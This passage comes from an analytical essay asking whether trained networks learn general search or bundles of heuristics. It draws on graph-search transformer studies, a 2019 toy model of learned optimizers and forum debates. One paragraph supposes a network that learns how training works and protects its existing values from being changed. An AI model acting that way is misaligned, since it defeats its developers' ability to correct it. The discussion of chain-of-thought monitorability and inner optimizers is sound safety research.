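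*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) also found that training succeeds less often as graphs grow, on a related task where several chains lead out from one point. But it attributes some of the difficulty to peculiarities of the task, so search in general may be easier to learn than these failures suggest.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transformers can learn to identify which points in a graph are connected. Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 points were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains, they almost never got the whole graph right. They had learned to treat points with many links as probably connected, which usually works in random graphs.

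For a simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues proved that *L* layers can trace connections of up to 3^*L* steps, or nine steps with two layers. Training graphs within this limit strengthen the exact method. On graphs with longer paths, the exact method misses some connections that the link-counting heuristic gets right, so training strengthens the heuristic. When the researchers removed the graphs with longer paths, standard transformers learned a method that also worked on the chains. Leaving in a small share of longer paths did no harm.

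The network learned the heuristic partly because the exact method needed more layers than the network had, which is a limit on running time more than a failure of training to reach that method. The remedy was to remove the hard examples. Ordinary training data presumably contains many problems that are too long to solve in one forward pass. On this account, those problems would push a network toward heuristics even if it could learn to search on shorter ones.

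With a suitable curriculum, gradient descent can provably learn to search. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved this for a two-layer transformer that writes out a depth-first search, and showed that it also works on new graphs. Their proof keeps the first layer fixed and uses carefully arranged, symmetric training data. They also proved that weights exist that let a deeper transformer look much further ahead, up to 33 steps with eight layers, but they did not prove that training would find those weights. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a transformer learns to search trees one level deep, then two levels deep, and can then search much deeper ones.

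### When partial search pays

Whether a partial search improves accuracy depends on the mix of problems. Suppose the start has two exits, only one of which leads to the goal, and the goal is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 20 steps away. A network that can look *d* steps ahead solves *d*/20 of the problems and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 50 + 2.5*d* percent, and each additional step of lookahead adds 2.5 percentage points. If every goal is 20 steps away, the first 19 steps of lookahead add nothing, as with parity.

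This helps explain why the two-stage curriculum works, but it can't be the full explanation. Saparov and colleagues' balanced examples also covered an even range of distances, and their transformers still failed on large graphs. Looking one step ahead helps only after the network has learned to match each link's endpoint with the links that start there, and learning to do that may get harder as the number of points grows.

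Search is easier to reach in chess, because it can develop from a heuristic in steps that each improve play. A network that can judge how good a position is can play better by comparing the positions that each legal move leads to, and better still by considering the opponent's reply. The Sokoban planners that training did find extend routes one square at a time, and a partial route is probably useful too, since it can show which way to push first. In the game built on SHA-256, however, a partial calculation doesn't improve play, so gradient descent would have nothing to follow.

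### One picture, two networks

The route can also affect how a network computes its output without changing the output itself. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose their favorites from 15 pictures at a time and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. The second had the same architecture but started from new random weights, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

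The results look identical, but the Picbreeder network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and reuses it in later ones. The trained network builds the two sides separately and has no symmetric representation before its output layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. They suspect that large models have it too, and cite GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but its correct answers don't show whether it uses the same method for both sets of objects.

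They attribute much of the difference to the order of learning. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetric long before they looked like a face, and looked like a face before they looked like a skull. Gradient descent optimized for the skull image from the start. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't explain the contrast, because in earlier work it produced more bloated networks when researchers gave it Picbreeder images as targets.

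A network that stores one side of the skull and reflects it should take fewer bits than one that stores both sides. Both networks fit the picture, so any effective pressure toward short descriptions should favor reuse. However, Kumar and colleagues didn't count bits, and a network under no such pressure could look just as tangled. Their experiment, which covers only a few pictures, therefore supports the idea that the route to a solution matters but doesn't show that the route prevented compression. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses similar pairs of networks to study how the difference affects later learning, and the better-organized ones retain old skills better.

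Thane Ruthenis made a related point about goals in 2022, in reply to Wentworth's claim that compactness probably rules out a bundle of heuristics. Ruthenis wasn't sure the claim was wrong, but thought the paths gradient descent is likely to take could change the form of the final compressed policy in unintuitive ways. For example, a network might become good at strategy well before it performed optimally in training. It could then figure out how training works and protect the messy set of values it had at that point, while the rest of it kept getting more compact. The result would be a short policy, but not the search with simple objectives that Wentworth expected.

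Limits on what training can reach can also favor simplicity. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyzed networks that start with very small weights. Early in training the neurons turn toward a few shared directions, so a wide network behaves like a narrow one. With enough noisy data from a straight-line relationship, it then settles near the best straight-line fit and never reaches the lowest training loss, which would require fitting the noise. A proponent could cite this as compression pressure that needs no penalty. But this pressure favors functions that use few directions, and a search procedure may need many.

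### Would the obstacle block search too?

The reply is convincing for multiplication, where a better solution exists for the same network but ordinary training doesn't find it. It is less convincing for addition, the objection's main example. If a network has access to the digits, each column it uses improves its answers, and small transformers have learned exact addition. The last few columns improve the answers very little, which may explain why some networks stop at an approximate rule for carrying. But GPT-J makes many mistakes even on two-digit sums, so it could still improve a lot.

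A proponent could reply that representing whole numbers as single tokens puts adding by columns out of reach, but learning to add just the last digits would already improve a model's predictions, as it seems to have done in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A better test would be to train a language model with Bai and colleagues' method of gradually deleting the intermediate steps. If the model then added exactly and kept doing so through further ordinary training, the problem was that ordinary training could not get to exact addition from where it started. If the model went back to heuristics, the problem was that the training objective did not favor exact addition.

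Even where the reply succeeds, a proponent has to explain why gradient descent would reach search but not exact arithmetic. The chess example suggests an answer for tasks in which judging a situation is useful by itself and each extra bit of lookahead helps a little. But each new heuristic also helps immediately on those tasks, and heuristics learned first leave less for search to add. In the maze example, rules that get 90% of the junctions right leave only the other 10% for search to improve. A half-built search that handles only the easy junctions would then add almost nothing, because the heuristics already handle them.

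## The reply that search appears only above a capability threshold

Search adds little as long as heuristics handle most of the situations a network faces. According to the threshold reply, heuristics no longer handle most situations once tasks are varied and hard enough. Training can tune good heuristics for one narrow task, but not separate ones for thousands of very different tasks, so at some point a general method does better. On this view, researchers who find heuristics inside networks have mostly studied networks below the threshold.

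### The 2019 model

Hubinger and colleagues put this idea into a simple model that measures optimization power in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining policies, so 10 bits can pick out one policy in 1,024. Training provides P bits, roughly in proportion to its length. The environment contains N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy.

If training spends its bits on tuning heuristics, it has to divide them among the N kinds. It can also build a network that applies *x* bits itself, by searching when it runs. Building that network takes f(*x*) bits of the training budget, but the search then works in full on whichever task comes up. Each kind of task therefore gets

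(P − f(*x*))/N + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose that f(*x*) = 100*x*. One more bit of search adds 1 bit to every kind of task and takes away 100/N bits of tuning, so search pays once N exceeds 100. If P is 10,000, training can afford at most 100 bits of search:

| Kinds of task (N) | Bits per task with heuristics only | Bits per task with search only |
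|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Above 100 kinds, the network uses no heuristics. The switch is sudden because the penalty is linear. If the penalty were *x*² instead, the best amount of search would be N/2 bits, up to the limit of 100, so search would grow steadily with variety, with no threshold.

The crossover at 100 also does not depend on P, because ten times as much training multiplies every figure in the last two columns by ten. So this version gives a threshold in the variety of tasks, but not in the amount of training. There is also a threshold in the amount of training if a half-built search is useless. Suppose that any working search takes 5,000 bits before it helps, plus 100 for each bit it applies. With P below 5,000, training can't produce search however varied the tasks are. Search needs more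 than 600 kinds of task when P is 6,000, more than 200 when P is 10,000, and more than about 105 when P is 100,000.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They point out that a network's running time limits how many bits it can apply. A search with time to check 5 million candidates one at a time applies about 22 bits. With the straight-line cost and 200 kinds of task, the best policy then gets 22 bits from search and 39 from heuristics. So a network well above the threshold could still get most of its performance from heuristics.

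They also admit that N is vague. A thousand random mazes could count as a thousand kinds of task or as one, depending on how finely someone divides tasks.

The model does not include description length. The cost f(*x*) measures how hard it is for training to find a search procedure, which may have little to do with how many bits the procedure takes to write down. Even if the model is right, it supports learned search without supporting the compression argument. A proponent can derive a similar threshold from description lengths. If heuristics take 1,000 bits for each kind of task, and a general routine takes 100,000 bits plus 100 bits to describe each kind, the routine is shorter above 111 kinds.

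### When each new task makes search more expensive

Both calculations assume that one search procedure can serve every task, with little added for each one. Hubinger and colleagues justified this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. In the 2019 comments, Rohin Shah called that "blatantly false" unless the only optimizers are idealized agents that no one could build. A practical optimizer needs knowledge of its environment, or it will repeat work that training has already done.

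Shah's examples came from computer science. One is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Nobody knows a fast method for the general problem, but one exists for lists where each condition involves at most two values. Similarly, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the network has no loops and hard if it may have them. An optimizer that exploits such structure is much faster, but it works only where the structure exists.

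Hubinger accepted that the difficulty of building an optimizer varies with the environment, and that the claim should be reworded to require only that this difficulty be *relatively* independent of the environment. He suspected that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need, and less in how hard it is to build an optimizer for them. Shah had the opposite intuition, "quite strongly", and they did not resolve the disagreement.

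Their disagreement makes a large difference in the model. Suppose each kind of task adds *k* to what a bit of search requires, so that f(*x*) = (100 + *k*N)*x*. Search is then favored only if N exceeds 100 + *k*N. With *k* at 0.5 the threshold doubles to 200 kinds of task, and with *k* at 0.9 it rises to 1,000. If *k* is 1 or more, search is never favored, however varied the training. The Sokoban network is evidence that *k* is above zero, since its planning weights would be of little use in another game. No one has estimated *k* for a network that learns many games.

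Shah added that search generalizes well only if an agent can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of its games, which supply most of this information. The developers of the best systems for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft did not use AlphaZero's approach, and Shah thought those systems did most of their optimization in training. Both games are hard and varied, so this seems to be evidence against a threshold. But as Shah acknowledged, a network could have been searching internally without anyone detecting it.

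### How Vendrov and Wentworth drew the line

In August 2022, Ivan Vendrov agreed with Wentworth that training would favor search with simple objectives, but expected this only from "massively multi-task training". If developers trained an AI only to make people smile, he thought it more likely to learn a bundle of situation-specific heuristics, because it would gain nothing from the generality of search. He knew of no direct evidence that search was simpler than heuristics in a network's weights, and wanted someone to test whether it was. Later in the discussion he gave up this qualified view, citing his critique of the compression argument.

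Wentworth expected general problem-solving to arise both from the variety of things a network has to do to perform well in training and from the range of subproblems within any hard problem. If he is right, a single difficult task can supply much of the variety that Vendrov wanted from many tasks, and the threshold is lower than you would expect from the number of tasks.

He guessed that a network would contain "basically just one" general routine, or at most a few for different classes of problem. He defined search broadly, so the routine could also store solutions to common subproblems and use heuristics that are specific to one environment but useful for many goals.

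This answered the complaint that constantly running a search wastes time, but it also brought his position close to the rival view. That view's proponent replied that they had meant a spread of situation-specific computations to include stored solutions and heuristics, and asked whether the two of them disagreed at all.

### Whether the broader meaning is enough

Suppose a network has a 40-kilobyte planning routine and 4 megabytes of stored solutions and heuristics. The network does general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, but stored solutions and heuristics make up 99% of its length. Compression may explain why the routine exists, but Wentworth can no longer use it to rule out a bundle of heuristics.

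The argument about safety weakens too, because it relies on the claim that a searching network must have an objective. If a search routine accepts any goal, we still don't know where its goals come from or whether they stay the same across situations. Shah had expected something similar in 2019, namely systems with broad abilities that work in fairly new domains but don't divide cleanly into an objective and the abilities that serve it. His example was people, who may start out wanting a family and later decide to devote themselves to public service. He thought such systems could be safer than the ones Hubinger and colleagues described, or more dangerous, for instance because their objectives change.

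The broader meaning of "search" still supports a concern that capable networks will pursue unintended goals in new situations, but it does not justify inferring that a network that searches has one fixed objective. Much of the 2019 argument rests on that inference.

The threshold might also never matter if developers build the search by hand. One commenter expected them to, as they had for game-playing systems. Wentworth hoped they would, because people could then find the objective and replace it. Hubinger and colleagues thought that built-in search would reduce the benefit of learning another search, though it might not eliminate that benefit.

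### Search in written reasoning

Language models that reason in writing often try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. Hubinger and colleagues had expected memory to favor search, because a system that can save its intermediate results has more time to compute. A network with 50 sequential steps per forward pass would get 50,000 by writing 1,000 tokens, and each result can guide the next step.

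A model that has time to search does not necessarily use it systematically. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) argues that methods based on written chains of thought follow a single line of reasoning and have no mechanism for backtracking systematically or covering the space of possibilities. It also cites work in which models did better in some cases without long written reasoning.

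Training on written searches does not guarantee an improvement either. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared models trained on written-out depth-first searches with a model trained to give solutions directly. Adding a mixture of 32 depth-first and breadth-first strategies did not clearly improve on depth-first search alone, and the searching models still struggled to beat the direct one. A model trained on searches with one intermediate step left out of each did better. It roughly matched the direct model and solved every problem the original searching model had solved, plus some others. This suggests that the network could do part of the work internally, and that some of the written search was unnecessary.

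Stronger models may write out less search. In an essay that appeared in Chinese as 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka suggested that written reasoning gets shorter because better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. A commenter in the 2019 discussion had seen the same thing in a child who solved new logic puzzles by trial and error, then learned to recognize solutions early, and went back to trial and error when the puzzles got harder. If networks learn this way, search is most visible on tasks at the edge of their ability and further training turns it into heuristics, rather than search taking over above a capability threshold.

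A search in text is also weaker evidence for the compression argument than a search in the weights. The weights only need to contain a way to choose the next step, because the loop comes from running the network again on what it has written. Human writing contains many examples of trial and error that a model can imitate. The objective usually comes from the text too, such as a request to solve a particular equation, and changes with the next request.

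A model's written arithmetic can look like a general algorithm even when the model has learned one that works only for numbers of familiar length. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained small transformers to write out their working. Switching to the digit-by-digit division method taught in schools, and teaching the simpler operations first, raised accuracy from 4% to 86.7%. Multiplication kept failing, although the model got the partial products right, because it then had to sum as many as nine of them in a single step. Its accuracy was zero on four-digit numbers, which it had not trained on. These networks had about 10 million parameters outside their vocabulary tables, so larger ones may well generalize better.

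### Reasoning without written steps

Evidence about search in the weights has to come from what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that this unaided reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls, and that some changes in architecture also help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the forum user draganover collected further evidence that lower perplexity and better unaided reasoning go together.

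This fits the idea that scale brings more internal computation, but it doesn't show what that computation is. Lower perplexity means a better fit to the data, or fewer bits of |D:H|, but it doesn't show whether the network's description got shorter. A steady relationship also looks unlike a sudden switch from heuristics to search, although an average over many tasks could hide a switch in each one.

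More sequential steps explain at most part of the progress. The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing each token. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. For a search that examines one candidate after another, doubling the steps doubles the number of candidates. With 35 legal moves per chess position, that adds about a fifth of a move of lookahead. A parallel method could gain much more. In the graph-searching transformers, each layer can double the distance covered, so twice as many layers would square it.

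*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui, 2026) reports search-like behavior in Huginn-0125, an openly available looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats a block of four layers as often as the user chooses. On multiple-choice questions, Cui tracked the probability the model gave each answer after each repetition. The model first spread its probability over several answers, then favored one, and either settled on it or switched. It switched in 32% of cases, usually away from the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and switching improved accuracy by 34%. Replacing the plausible wrong answers with unrelated ones shortened the exploration by 54%, and the model never settled when no option was correct.

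This is close to learned search, but the question supplies the candidates, so the model doesn't have to generate any. Its shifting probabilities could also come from a process that gradually gathers evidence for each answer, without a separate step that evaluates the answers.

A far smaller network can benefit from many more repetitions. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Shiwei Liu, 2026) describes a looped model with 7 million parameters that solves 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and keeps improving beyond 20,000 steps. Earlier looped models often overwrote correct deductions and even undid finished solutions, whereas this one learns which past results to keep. The result shows that a small model can solve hard problems through long internal computation. It does not establish that the model searches, because it may be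 narrowing down each square by elimination instead of trying out alternatives.

### What would count against a threshold

If proponents don't specify where the threshold lies, no result can refute their reply. When researchers find heuristics rather than search, a proponent can say that the network was too small or its training too narrow.

The evidence so far fits poorly with simple versions of the reply. Language models with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on extremely varied text, still do arithmetic with heuristics. The Sokoban network is far smaller and trained on only one game, yet it plans. So narrow search requires neither great size nor many kinds of task, and having both did not produce exact addition. A loop seems to matter more, though Leela looks ahead without one. A proponent can answer that the threshold applies only to *general* search, which is what Vendrov and Wentworth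 had in mind, but then the Sokoban results no longer support the reply either.

To make the reply testable, its proponents would have to specify in advance what qualifies as search, whether written steps are included, and how to count kinds of task. Researchers could then train networks of one size on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 families of puzzles, with the same total training. The straight-line model predicts that above some number of families, the networks will replace their heuristics and get much better at unfamiliar families. Wentworth's version predicts that they will plan with the same components in every family, so switching those off will damage planning in all of them. Reducing the number of families again should bring the heuristics back, much as networks that had grokked returned to memorizing when they trained on less data.

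Repeating the experiment with longer training would distinguish between two forms of the model. If search has a large fixed cost, more training should lower the number of families it takes to produce search. If the cost rises linearly from zero, more training should make no difference.

Networks that kept separate planning components for each family, however many families they learned, would be evidence against Wentworth's version. Evidence for Shah's view would be larger networks that, trained in the same way, played just as well with less internal search. Better performance alone would not settle the question, because Shah also expected it from heuristics. A growing sensitivity to graders under varied training would not settle it either, because reward can explain that without compression.

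The same experiments should include exact algorithms. If varied, demanding training eventually favors short general methods, arithmetic without written working should also become exact, at least for numbers short enough to add in one forward pass. Researchers could test successive models on increasingly long sums. An exact method should stay accurate up to the length at which the network runs out of steps, while heuristics should lose accuracy gradually as the numbers grow. If general search appeared and addition stayed approximate, a proponent would still have to explain why a short addition program had a higher capability threshold than search.
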